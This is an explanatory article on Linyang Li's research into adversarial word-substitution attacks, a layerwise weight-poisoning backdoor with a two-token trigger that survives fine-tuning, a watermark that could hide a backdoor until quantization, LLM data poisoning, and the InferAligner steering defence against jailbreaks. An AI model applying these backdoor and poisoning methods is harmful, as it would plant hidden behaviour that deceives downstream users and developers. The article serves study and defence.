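# Linyang Li's work on backdoor attacks and inference-time safety alignment of language models

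## Linyang Li's career and early work on word-substitution attacks

Linyang Li is a natural language processing researcher whose papers cover attacks on language models, defences against those attacks, and ways of making the models safer and more honest. Li did doctoral research at Fudan University in Shanghai under Xipeng Qiu. The research focused on adversarial robustness, or how well a model performs when someone tampers with its input, according to *Linyang Li*, a short profile on the conference-talk site Underline. Qiu co-authored 21 of the 29 papers listed on Li's author page, *Linyang Li*, in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive.

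Between 2020 and 2023 much of that work concerned robustness, including a backdoor attack designed to survive later training. From 2023 the work focused more on safety and honesty, with papers on detecting machine-written text, watermarking model weights, and InferAligner, a method for steering a model away from harmful answers as it runs. The latest papers deal with reasoning and agents, which are models that work through many steps using software tools. Li is first author on five Anthology papers, all from 2020 to 2023, and a middle author on most of the later ones.

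Li's most recent work includes *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents working to a deadline. It lists Li second of eight authors, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and The Chinese University of Hong Kong. Researchers had usually measured a model's thinking time by the amount of text it generates, but an agent also waits for its tools, so Ma and colleagues measured clock time instead. In one text adventure game with instant tool responses, a model with 8 billion parameters outscored versions with 14 and 32 billion because it fitted more moves into the same minute or two. When each tool call took about 50 seconds, the largest version did best on all four games.

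Several researchers are named Linyang Li. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists papers under that name on gastric cancer and endoscopic imaging, so only affiliations and co-authors show which papers are this Li's. No interview or policy statement by Li appears to be on record, so readers have to infer Li's views on safety from co-written papers.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and adversarial examples

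Li's early work targets a way of building language software that became standard around 2018. Developers first pre-train a neural network on a large amount of general text, producing a pre-trained model that others can download. Users then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Li's attack papers centre on BERT, a pre-trained model that Google released in 2018. Its developers replaced some of the words in each sentence with a mask marker and trained the network to predict the missing words.

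An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model errs although a person would still judge it as before. The idea came from image recognition, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text allows nothing so fine, since the smallest possible change is a different character or word, and a reader can notice it. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote the requirement as two conditions. If F is the classifier, X the original text and X′ the altered one, then

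F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a measure of similarity and ε is the lowest similarity the attacker allows. A program can check the first condition exactly. It can only approximate the second, and most of the later dispute about these attacks comes down to how good the approximation is.

Jin and colleagues also built TextFooler, the attack Li compared later work against. TextFooler needs no access to the target model's internals, only the predicted label and confidence for each text it submits. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones matter most to the prediction, then replaces those with near neighbours from a table of word vectors in which synonyms lie close together. Filters keep the part of speech the same and compare the whole sentence before and after the replacement. However, a word has the same neighbours in every sentence because the table doesn't account for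 context.

### How BERT-Attack works

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaced the synonym table with BERT itself to get substitutes that fit their context. Li was first author, and the paper appeared at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. The target is usually a BERT model fine-tuned for a task, and the attacker uses a second, ordinary BERT to find words that will make the target fail.

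The program begins by ranking the words of the text. It covers each one with the mask marker and records how far the logit of the correct label falls, a logit being the raw score a classifier computes for a label before turning scores into probabilities. For a sentence S with correct label y, the importance of word w is

I(w) = o(S) − o(S∖w),

where o is the logit for y and S∖w is the sentence with w masked. Only a set percentage of the highest-ranked words are open to change. This ranking does real work. In a test on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the full attack cut the target's accuracy to 7.9%, while picking words at random left it at 20.2% and starting from the least important left it at 27.2%.

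Next the program passes the whole sentence through BERT once, with nothing masked, and keeps the K most likely words at each position. Leaving the original word visible is unusual because BERT was trained to predict hidden words. Li and colleagues explain the choice with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" is hidden, "dog" fits just as well, and nothing keeps the prediction close to the original meaning. A single unmasked pass also takes little computation because it produces candidates for every position at once. BERT splits rare words into fragments, so for these the program combines candidate fragments and keeps the combinations that BERT scores as most probable.

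Finally, the attack works down the ranked list, trying the candidates for each word. If one changes the predicted label, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's logit most and moves to the next word. It discards very common function words, and in sentiment tasks it uses a dictionary to discard antonyms. The antonym filter is necessary because BERT predicts words that fit the context, and "good" and "bad" fit most of the same contexts.

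In one of the paper's examples, taken from MNLI, a classifier has to decide whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence is "Some rooms have balconies" and the second is "All of the rooms have balconies off of them." The correct label is contradiction. When the attack changes "Some" to "Many", the classifier's answer changes to neutral. It is debatable whether the new answer is wrong. The original label relies on the everyday reading of "some" as "some but not all." "Many" invites the same reading, so a person who accepted the first label would probably keep it. But under strict logic both pairs are neutral, and the substitution also changes the quantity. A film-review example is less ambiguous, since replacing "story" with "plot" was enough to turn a negative prediction positive.

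The table gives the results Li and colleagues reported for four classification tasks. Each cell shows the target's accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed, and the average number of queries to the target per text.

| Task | Accuracy before | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.9% | 11.4%; 4.4%; 454 | 13.6%; 6.1%; 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 95.6% | 5.1%; 4.1%; 273 | 6.6%; 12.8%; 743 |
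| AG News (news topics) | 94.2% | 10.6%; 15.4%; 213 | 12.5%; 22.0%; 357 |
| Fake (fake-news detection) | 97.8% | 15.5%; 1.1%; 1,558 | 19.3%; 11.7%; 4,403 |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy on IMDB by only about two points more than TextFooler did. Its larger advantage was that it changed fewer words, nine or ten in an average IMDB review of 215, and used well under half as many queries. TextFooler did better on the very short second sentences of SNLI, another sentence-pair dataset, cutting accuracy to 4.0%. BERT-Attack cut it to 7.4%, perhaps because BERT had so little context to work with. Reviews altered to fool the standard BERT were also less effective against a larger BERT, which still classified 86% of them correctly.

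### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

In all of these figures, an attack counts as a success if the model's label changes and an automatic similarity score stays above a threshold. Li and colleagues also gave three human judges a shuffled mix of 100 original and 100 altered samples for each of two tasks. On IMDB, the judges' accuracy in naming the correct label fell from 0.91 on the original reviews to 0.85 on the altered ones, while their average rating out of 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.9 for meaning and from 3.9 to 3.7 for grammar. On MNLI, accuracy fell further, from 0.90 to 0.70, while the meaning rating fell from 3.9 to 3.7 and the grammar rating from 4.0 to 3.6.

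That MNLI figure deserves more weight than the paper gives it. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the many words that the two sentences of a pair share, since changing one of them makes the pair hard to judge. But if people no longer give the original label, the classifier has not necessarily made a mistake by changing its answer, and the text is not an adversarial example in the ordinary sense. A net loss of 20 points suggests that this happened in a sizeable share of cases.

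Hauser, Meng and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2021) argued the point much more strongly in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, which examined four attacks, including BERT-Attack and TextFooler. Crowdworkers saw 100 individual word changes from each attack, each highlighted in an eleven-word fragment. They rated whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). BERT-Attack's changes averaged 2.55, and only 7% scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). TextFooler's averaged 3.47, with 24% above 5.

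Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues then estimated how often every change in a successful attack would be acceptable. If each change is acceptable with probability p, an attack with i changes passes with probability roughly pⁱ. At p = 0.07, this gives 7% for one change and about 0.5% for two. Averaged over the number of words BERT-Attack actually changes, the estimate is below 2%. It is based on about seven acceptable changes in a sample of 100, and it treats changes as independent, which they are not. Neither weakness changes the conclusion that few attacks would pass. Even if p were twice as high, only about 2% of two-word attacks would pass.

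One study found meaning nearly intact and the other found it almost always lost because their judges had different tasks. Li's judges read whole texts, often hundreds of words long, and chose the label that applied. They also rated meaning, apparently without seeing the originals alongside, since the unaltered texts themselves scored only 4.1. The Zurich workers saw both versions together and judged whether one particular change altered the sense. Both findings can be true, because a review with nine odd words in it can still be plainly favourable. On IMDB, BERT-Attack mostly preserved the verdict a reader would reach but seldom preserved the meaning word by word, although the paper had promised both.

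Hauser and colleagues supported this by rerunning BERT-Attack with an added rule that a substitute had to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the kind of synonym table that TextFooler uses. The share of attempted attacks that succeeded dropped from 79% to 21% on AG News and from 93% to 50% on Yelp. Much of the attack's success had come from words that fit the sentence but meant something else. Li and colleagues had acknowledged this risk in their conclusion, noting that BERT's candidates are sometimes antonyms or irrelevant.

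The title *BERT is Robust!* overstates these results. Half of the Yelp reviews still changed label under the new rule, though that rule is loose, since TextFooler already applied it and crowdworkers rejected three-quarters of its changes. Under the strictest limits in the study, TextFooler still succeeded on 8% of AG News texts and 11% of Yelp reviews. BERT is therefore vulnerable to these attacks, but several times less so than the attack papers suggested.

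An attacker also has to search for this weakness. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, found that a search could defeat BERT on about 90% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. When they instead drew substitutions at random from the same candidate lists, BERT had a more than 90% chance of keeping the right label on more than 90% of the reviews. Harmful combinations therefore exist for almost every text but are a small share of the possible ones, which is why a model that fails under attack can still handle ordinary noise well.

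Newer models are still vulnerable, although plain word swaps seem to affect them less. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried a library of older attacks, including BERT-Attack, on three open chat-era models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice exam questions. For their main experiments they kept an attack that introduces typing errors and BAE, a similar method to BERT-Attack that also takes its substitutes from BERT. Both reduced accuracy moderately, BAE generally more so. The test used only 285 questions and gave the attacker access to the models' internal answer probabilities. By contrast, *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions with calibrated confidence, reports that synonym swaps and similar edits "barely move" the model it tests, Jev. Attackers also now have better tools than word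 lists. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), large language models wrote adversarial text that caused errors in classifiers built on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B and also worked on models not used in the attack.

### Li's defences

The simplest defence is to run the attack on the training data and train on the results. Li and colleagues tried this with BERT-Attack on MNLI, and accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%. The method is slow, and it prepares a model only for the substitutions in its training data. Li's two main defences avoid both problems by not generating real word substitutions.

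*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) applies virtual adversarial training to the vectors that represent words inside the network. The training program computes which small nudge to those vectors would raise the model's error most, adds it, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. Earlier versions of the method started each nudge from random values and capped its size over the whole sentence. *TAVAT* instead keeps a running table with one nudge for every word in the vocabulary, so a nudge computed for a word in one sentence carries over to later sentences that contain it. It also caps the nudges word by word, allowing larger ones where the model is more sensitive.

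This helped general performance more than security. BERT's average on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from 78.3 to 80.9, while its accuracy on IMDB under the TextFooler attack rose only from 13.6% to 15.8%. However, the attack needed 2,093 queries per review instead of 1,134, and changed 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. A review with one word in six replaced is a much poorer adversarial example, so the accuracy figure alone understates the benefit.

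The second defence cleans the text before classifying it. Li, Song and Qiu (2022) describe it in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, presented at the ACL conference in 2023. The method makes ten copies of each input, masks some words at random in each copy, and inserts extra masks between others. BERT fills the gaps, the classifier scores all ten reconstructions, and the average score determines the label. An attack depends on a few carefully chosen words, and random masking is likely to remove some of them in any given copy. The defender does not need to know which substitutes the attacker has available. In the full version, a single BERT model both fills the gaps and classifies the text, after joint training on the two tasks with vector nudges of the kind just described.

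On IMDB, with BERT-Attack choosing from 48 candidates per word, purification raised accuracy from 3.2% to 44.5%. On AG News, where texts average only 40 words, the gain was smaller, from 14.1% to 22.5%. The test was demanding because the attack could query the defended system and adapt to it. Hauser and colleagues also proposed a defence that averages over randomly altered copies of a text, which reduced attack success to below 5%. However, they applied it to finished adversarial texts and left open how well it would work against an attacker who could query the defended system.

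The size of the candidate list strongly affects purified accuracy, which was 76.7% on IMDB under BERT-Attack with 12 candidates per word instead of 48. Li and colleagues concluded from this, much like the Zurich group, that long candidate lists badly damage the text and that future attacks should have to succeed under tighter constraints. In one of their examples, TextFooler kept replacing words in a review until it contained the phrase "the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless", and the purified model still classified it correctly.

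They also suggested large language models as stronger tools for the cleaning step, and *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) did this by instructing such a model to rewrite the suspect text instead of using BERT to fill gaps. Certified defences aim to prove that no substitution within set limits can change the label, rather than to improve average performance. *S-GBT* (2026) is one such defence, and it cites an earlier one, based on random masking, that Li co-developed.

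## The backdoor attack that survives fine-tuning

BERT-Attack searches for weaknesses that a model already has, and it must repeat the search for every text. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness by training the model to give a chosen answer whenever a chosen trigger appears in the input, and to behave normally otherwise. The same trigger then works on texts the attacker has never seen, without querying the model first. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger.

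*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (EMNLP 2021) has six authors, all at Fudan, with Li as first author. In the threat it describes, an attacker takes a clean pre-trained model such as BERT, trains a backdoor into its weights and publishes the result. A user who can't afford to pre-train a model downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data, perhaps to filter spam. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning, anyone who knows the trigger can get spam through the filter. The attacker never touches the user's data but must guess the task. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has either the user's own dataset, which is plausible for public benchmarks, or a similar one.

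### Why earlier backdoors faded

Fine-tuning makes a backdoor attack harder even when the user doesn't suspect one. A network that trains on new data tends to lose what it learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The user's clean data contains no triggers, so nothing in it reinforces the backdoor.

Li and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier ones. BadNet, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg developed for image classifiers in 2017, trains a model on normal examples and examples that have the trigger and a false label. Li and colleagues adapted it to BERT. RIPPLe, which Kurita, Michel and Neubig published in 2020, adds a penalty during this training to make later fine-tuning less likely to undo the backdoor.

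Both methods measure the model's error only at its last layer. BERT is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below, and training on an error at the top changes mainly the upper layers. The user's later fine-tuning changes mainly the same layers, so it tends to overwrite the backdoor.

### Poisoning every layer and splitting the trigger

The 2021 paper's first idea is to measure the error at every layer. BERT puts a special classification token at the start of each text, and a classifier normally uses that token's activation from the last layer only. During poisoning, Li and colleagues take the activation from each layer, pass each one through the same simple classifier and add up the errors. An early layer's share of the total falls only if its own output already reflects the trigger. When the user later fine-tunes the model, the early layers change much less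 than the upper ones, so more of the backdoor remains.

The second idea is to use a pair of tokens as the trigger. Earlier attacks used a single rare token such as "cf", which a defender can find by inserting each token in the model's vocabulary into sample texts and checking which one pushes them all towards the same label. Li and colleagues trained the model to respond only when the text contains both tokens, such as "cf" and "bb".

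The attacker therefore trains on three versions of each text. At layer i, let Hᵢ be the activation for the clean text, H̃ᵢ the activation for the text with one of the two tokens, and Ĥᵢ the activation for the text with both. If F is the classifier, Y the correct label, Y* the attacker's label and ℓ the classification error, the training loss is

L = Σᵢ [ ℓ(F(Hᵢ), Y) + ℓ(F(H̃ᵢ), Y) + ℓ(F(Ĥᵢ), Y*) ].

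In words, every layer should lead to the correct label for a clean text, to the correct label for a text with half the trigger, and to the attacker's label for a text with the whole trigger. (The formula printed in the paper attaches the attacker's label to the clean text, apparently by a slip. The version here follows the paper's own definitions.)

Splitting the trigger makes a search for it take far longer. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a defender can test each token in 30,000 trials, but there are about 450 million possible pairs (30,000 × 29,999 / 2), or 15,000 times as many. If testing the single tokens took an hour, testing the pairs would take about 20 months. A third token would multiply the work by another 10,000.

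### How well the attack worked

Li and colleagues tested the attack on two film-review datasets, IMDB and SST-2, whose texts are much shorter, and two email datasets, Lingspam and Enron. They poisoned BERT, fine-tuned it for three passes over clean data and inserted one trigger at a random place in each test text. The attacker wanted the model to label reviews "negative" and email "not spam". The table gives the label flip rates. "Clean" means an unpoisoned model, whose flip rate reflects its ordinary mistakes.

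| Fine-tuned on | Poisoned on | Clean | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise | Layerwise, two-token trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
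| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7% | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% | 72.4% |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 32.2% |

On SST-2, layerwise poisoning flipped three times as many labels as RIPPLe. It also reduced accuracy on clean text from 92.5% to 89.5%, and the two-token version reduced it to 87.5%. A user who knew what BERT normally scores on SST-2 might notice a drop of that size, although BadNet and RIPPLe also lowered accuracy by one or two points.

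On film reviews, the attack was weakest when Li and colleagues poisoned on SST-2 and fine-tuned on IMDB, where it flipped only 15.0% of labels, against 8.6% for a clean model. They attributed this to length. SST-2 texts average 10 words and IMDB reviews 230, so a single trigger has less effect in an IMDB review. Inserting ten triggers in each review raised the flip rate to 55.7%, but a reader is more likely to notice ten nonsense tokens than one. When the user fine-tuned on Lingspam, layerwise poisoning by itself did better than the older methods only if the attacker lacked that dataset and had to use Enron instead. When the attacker poisoned on Lingspam and the user fine-tuned on Enron, it flipped 2.4% of labels, its lowest rate in any of the tests, and the older methods flipped about as few. The two-token trigger did better than the single-token one on all the spam tests, perhaps because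 the model had to learn a link between the two tokens that fine-tuning does not easily remove.

The comparison on film reviews also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Li and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.0001, above what they give as the normal range for BERT, 0.00002 to 0.00005. At 0.00002, all the backdoors on SST-2 survived. The older ones began to fade at 0.00005 and fell below a 50% flip rate only at about 0.00007. The gap of 18.0% to 56.5% was therefore measured under unusually heavy fine-tuning, and a typical user would probably see a smaller one. RIPPLe might also have done better if Li and colleagues had tested the full method. They left out the component that rewrites word vectors directly because they thought including it would make the comparison unfair.

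A separate test supports the explanation more directly. After fine-tuning a poisoned model on SST-2, Li and colleagues had the classifier predict from the classification token at each layer. The trigger still flipped predictions from the early layers, which were correct on clean text, and the flip rate dropped only in the top few layers. They then replaced the trigger with another rare token, "nm", and measured how far the classification token's activation moved. It moved from the first layers onwards in the layerwise model, but hardly moved in the early layers of a RIPPLe model or a clean model. The backdoor was therefore in the early layers, as intended, although Li and colleagues ran this test on only one dataset.

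### Whether defences can remove it

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that "previous defense methods cannot resist" the attack, but they only tested raising the learning rate and searching for single-token triggers, and only on BERT classifiers. They didn't try filtering suspicious words out of the input or repairing the weights, which other researchers later did with considerable success.

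One early repair method resets the top layers of the network before fine-tuning, on the assumption that the backdoor is there. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) points out that this fails against layerwise poisoning, which puts the backdoor in lower layers.

*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) instead repairs the whole network. It takes each weight at random from either the suspect model or a clean copy of the original BERT, restores the 200 word vectors that look most suspicious, then fine-tunes the mixture on 64 clean examples. On SST-2, this cut the layerwise attack's flip rate from 100% to 15.77% and lowered accuracy by about two points. On QNLI, a harder task with pairs of sentences, the flip rate fell to 23.99%, but accuracy dropped by seven points.

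Fine-tuning on the 64 examples without mixing left the flip rate at 100% for both Li's layerwise backdoor and the simplest single-word backdoor. Fine-tuning on so few examples is therefore too weak a test to distinguish the two attacks. When Zhang and colleagues applied mixing, the simple backdoor's flip rate fell to 14.19%, and the layerwise backdoor was barely harder to remove.

A later method from the same group removed the layerwise backdoor more easily than an ordinary single-word one. The method, described in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compares how far each weight has moved from its original value with how much that weight matters for clean data. It then resets weights that have moved suspiciously far and mostly leaves the others alone. On average, it reduced the flip rate to 13.55% for the layerwise attack and 24.71% for the single-word backdoor.

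ONION, one of the simplest defences in the 2022 tests, was also the most effective against the layerwise attack. It uses a language model to find words that don't belong in a sentence and deletes them before classification. This reduced the flip rate on SST-2 to 11.04%, close to a clean model's error rate. The attack in these tests used a single-word trigger, so they don't show whether ONION stops a two-word trigger. It probably would, because "cf" and "bb" each look out of place and deleting either one disables the trigger. ONION inspects the text as it arrives, so it doesn't need to search Li's 450 million possible pairs, as a defender looking for the trigger in the vocabulary would.

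The weight repairs have a more serious limitation, because both methods from Zhang's group assume that the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning and that the defender can get clean pre-trained weights for comparison. The 2023 paper acknowledges that its method fails if the backdoor is already in the pre-trained weights, which is the threat Li and colleagues described. A user can download Google's original BERT, but a model that only the attacker has published may have no clean copy.

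In *MBTSAD*, Ding, Niu and Yi (2025) tried to defend against backdoors without clean weights. Their method retrains a copy of the suspect model on text with some words split in two, so that "stirring" becomes "st irring". It then trains the original model to match the copy's attention patterns (how strongly each word draws on the others). They tested it on BERT against three attacks, including layerwise poisoning, and reported results comparable to those of methods that use clean weights. However, the defender needs a fifth of the clean training data, far more than 64 examples.

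### Backdoors in large generative models

All of this concerns classifiers that choose between a few labels. A backdoor in a model that writes text can do more, such as make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attacker also may not need to publish weights, because developers train these models on text from the public web, where anyone can plant documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned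 document contained normal text, a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Planting a backdoor is therefore easier than researchers had thought, but the backdoor may not last. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors that made models switch from English to German. More training on clean text slowly weakened these backdoors. German answers stood in for harmful ones, so the team then imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer in English even when the question was in German. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, an open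 model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero.

These results don't show whether a backdoor would persist in a leading model. Souly and colleagues note that earlier experiments on a model from Anthropic's Claude family found backdoors that persisted through safety training, particularly in larger models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Their own persistence tests used simpler training and, in Pythia's case, a smaller model. Souly and colleagues also poisoned training data without controlling where in the network the backdoor formed, so their work doesn't show whether layerwise poisoning would make a backdoor in a generative model last longer.

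A backdoor's location does seem to matter in larger models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on poisoned data, freezing the five layers where its internal representations shift most hindered the backdoor more than freezing other layers. Defences have also been extended to larger models. *DUP* (2025) detects poisoned inputs and uses the results in further training to erase the backdoor. It was tested on two large language models and two older pre-trained ones.

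### A watermark that quantization hides

Li later used hidden behaviour in weights to protect models, as joint first author of *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The method is meant to let developers publish a model's weights while discouraging people from breaking the licence. When someone runs the model at full precision, it produces a fixed message, the watermark, instead of a normal answer. The model answers normally when it is quantized, which means that each weight is stored as a small whole number to save memory. Anyone who tries to use or retrain the full-precision weights therefore sees the message.

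The method relies on rounding. The 8-bit quantization that Li and colleagues used scales each row of weights so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds the rest to whole numbers. If the largest weight in a row is 1.27, every weight between 0.496 and 0.504 becomes 50, so training can move a weight of 0.500 anywhere in that range without changing the quantized model. They trained the watermark into the full-precision model while keeping every weight within its range, which extends 0.4 of a rounding step in either direction.

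With these small changes, the watermark appeared in 100% of tests on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and 81% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, while the quantized versions kept producing normal text. Simpler approaches failed. Training without limits put the watermark into the quantized model as well, and undoing every change that affected the quantized model left almost no watermark.

Unlike the layerwise backdoor, the watermark did not survive further training. After Li and colleagues pre-trained the watermarked GPT-Neo further, the message appeared in 0% to 15% of tests, depending on the type of watermark and the data. They argue that the watermark still offers some protection because further pre-training might damage the model, but they did not measure the damage. Someone with a modest amount of text and computing power could probably remove the watermark.

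Li and colleagues also built a reverse version, which they thought might be more practical. The full-precision LLaMA behaves normally, and the quantized model produces the message in 81% to 85% of tests that include a trigger phrase. They present this as another watermark, but a malicious publisher could use it to plant a backdoor that stays inactive until someone quantizes the model. A user who tested only the full-precision weights would not find the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

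## InferAligner: steering a model away from harmful answers as it runs

Fine-tuning can make a model unsafe even when nobody attacks it. Developers such as Meta often release both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat model, which has further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A bank that fine-tunes the base model on its own data gets a specialized model with no training to refuse such requests. In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B for finance and found that it gave harmful answers to 38.4% of harmful requests.

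The usual remedy is more training, which takes data and computing power and can make the model worse at its intended task. When Pengyu Wang and colleagues added 100 examples of safe answers to the fine-tuning data for a medical model, its accuracy on exam questions fell from 42.7% to 40.1%. InferAligner instead changes the model's activations while it answers, without changing its weights, an approach known as inference-time alignment. The paper appeared at EMNLP 2024, with Wang as first author and Li as third of nine.

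### How the method works

Wang and colleagues guess that a model without safety training may recognise a harmful request but fail to refuse it. InferAligner therefore uses the target model, the one that needs protection, to recognise harmful requests. It takes the push towards refusal from an aligned model, usually the chat model that the developer built from the same base.

Both parts rely on the same calculation. An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given token. The program runs N harmful prompts P⁻ and N harmless prompts P⁺ through a model and records the activation a for the last token of each, by which point the model has processed the whole request. At layer l it computes

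v′ₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ aₗ(Pᵢ⁻) − (1/N) Σⱼ aₗ(Pⱼ⁺),  vₗ = v′ₗ / ‖v′ₗ‖.

This vector is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, scaled to length 1. The version computed from the target model, sₗ, is used to detect harmful requests, and the version from the aligned sibling, θₗ, is the steering vector.

Detection works through a gate:

gₗ = 1 if aₗ(P)ᵀsₗ + bₗ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

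The product aₗ(P)ᵀsₗ measures how far the new prompt's activation lies in the harmful direction. The bias bₗ is minus the average of this product over the prompts used for extraction, so the boundary falls halfway between the harmful and harmless averages. An operator can raise bₗ to make the model more cautious. The gate from the most accurate layer can also control all the other layers.

The last step adds the steering vector to the activation x′ₗ at every token position:

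xₗ = x′ₗ + α · gₗ · θₗ,

where α sets the strength. When the gate is closed, the added term is zero and the model runs exactly as before. Wang and colleagues set α to 4 for most models. In 7-billion-parameter models they steered layers 12 to 23, in the middle of the network, not the early layers where Li's backdoor attack hid its trigger.

A made-up example with two numbers per activation, instead of thousands, shows both steps. Suppose the target model's activations average (5, 6) on harmful prompts and (2, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives s = (0.6, 0.8). The two averages project onto s at 7.8 and 2.8, and their midpoint is 5.3, so b = −5.3. A new request with activation (4, 5) projects to 6.4, and since 6.4 − 5.3 = 1.1 is positive, the gate opens. If the sibling's vector is θ = (0.8, 0.6), the program adds 4 × (0.8, 0.6), which moves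 the activation to (7.2, 7.4). A request with activation (3, 2) projects to 3.4, so the gate stays closed and the activation doesn't change.

### How well it worked

The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions, and the harmless ones from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods. Wang and colleagues used 64 of each to compute the vectors and kept the other 456 harmful instructions for testing. They also made 500 jailbreak prompts by combining 50 of those 456 with each of ten jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training, for instance by asking it to play a role.

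GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether each answer was harmful. On 120 answers that the team had labelled by hand, it was right 98.2% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the best of three older methods.

The table compares InferAligner with two kinds of safety training and two safety prompts. Each cell gives accuracy on the model's own task, then the attack success rate on plain harmful requests, then the rate on jailbreaks.

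| Version of LLaMA2-7B | Finance | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned base model | 92.9%; 38.4%; 48.2% | 42.7%; 31.6%; 21.4% | 39.0%; 36.8%; 42.2% |
| Same, with 100 safety examples in training | 92.9%; 0.7%; 13.4% | 40.1%; 0.0%; 0.6% | 36.7%; 0.2%; 14.0% |
| Same, with Self-Reminder prompt | 92.8%; 25.0%; 34.8% | 43.4%; 29.2%; 25.8% | 38.0%; 14.9%; 37.2% |
| Same, with Goal Priority prompt | 92.4%; 21.3%; 25.8% | 43.8%; 11.0%; 13.6% | 39.3%; 7.5%; 4.2% |
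| Same, with InferAligner | 92.9%; 0.0%; 0.2% | 42.7%; 0.0%; 0.0% | 39.0%; 0.0%; 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned chat model | 93.7%; 0.7%; 1.0% | 40.6%; 0.2%; 1.4% | 36.8%; 0.7%; 2.6% |

InferAligner stopped almost every harmful answer, including answers to jailbreaks. The 100 safety examples were much less reliable against jailbreaks. The safety prompts helped far less.

The last row shows InferAligner's closest competitor, for which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model instead of the base model. In finance, this model gave about three harmful answers to the 456 plain requests and five to the 500 jailbreaks, and it was slightly more accurate than InferAligner. A bank would therefore have little reason to prefer InferAligner. InferAligner's advantage is in medicine and mathematics, where the fine-tuned chat model was about two points less accurate. In mathematics, that difference is 29 problems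 out of 1,319, which could be partly chance.

Later results make the chat route look riskier than this table does. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 12 datasets, one at a time. Averaged across datasets, the share of harmful answers rose from at most 5% to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the safety test. The share varied widely by dataset. The LLaMA model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of AdvBench prompts after training on news topics and to 85.6% after training on a general instruction dataset. The low figures for Wang's chat models may therefore be partly due to the particular model and training data, and a developer could not count on repeating them.

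### Models that take images

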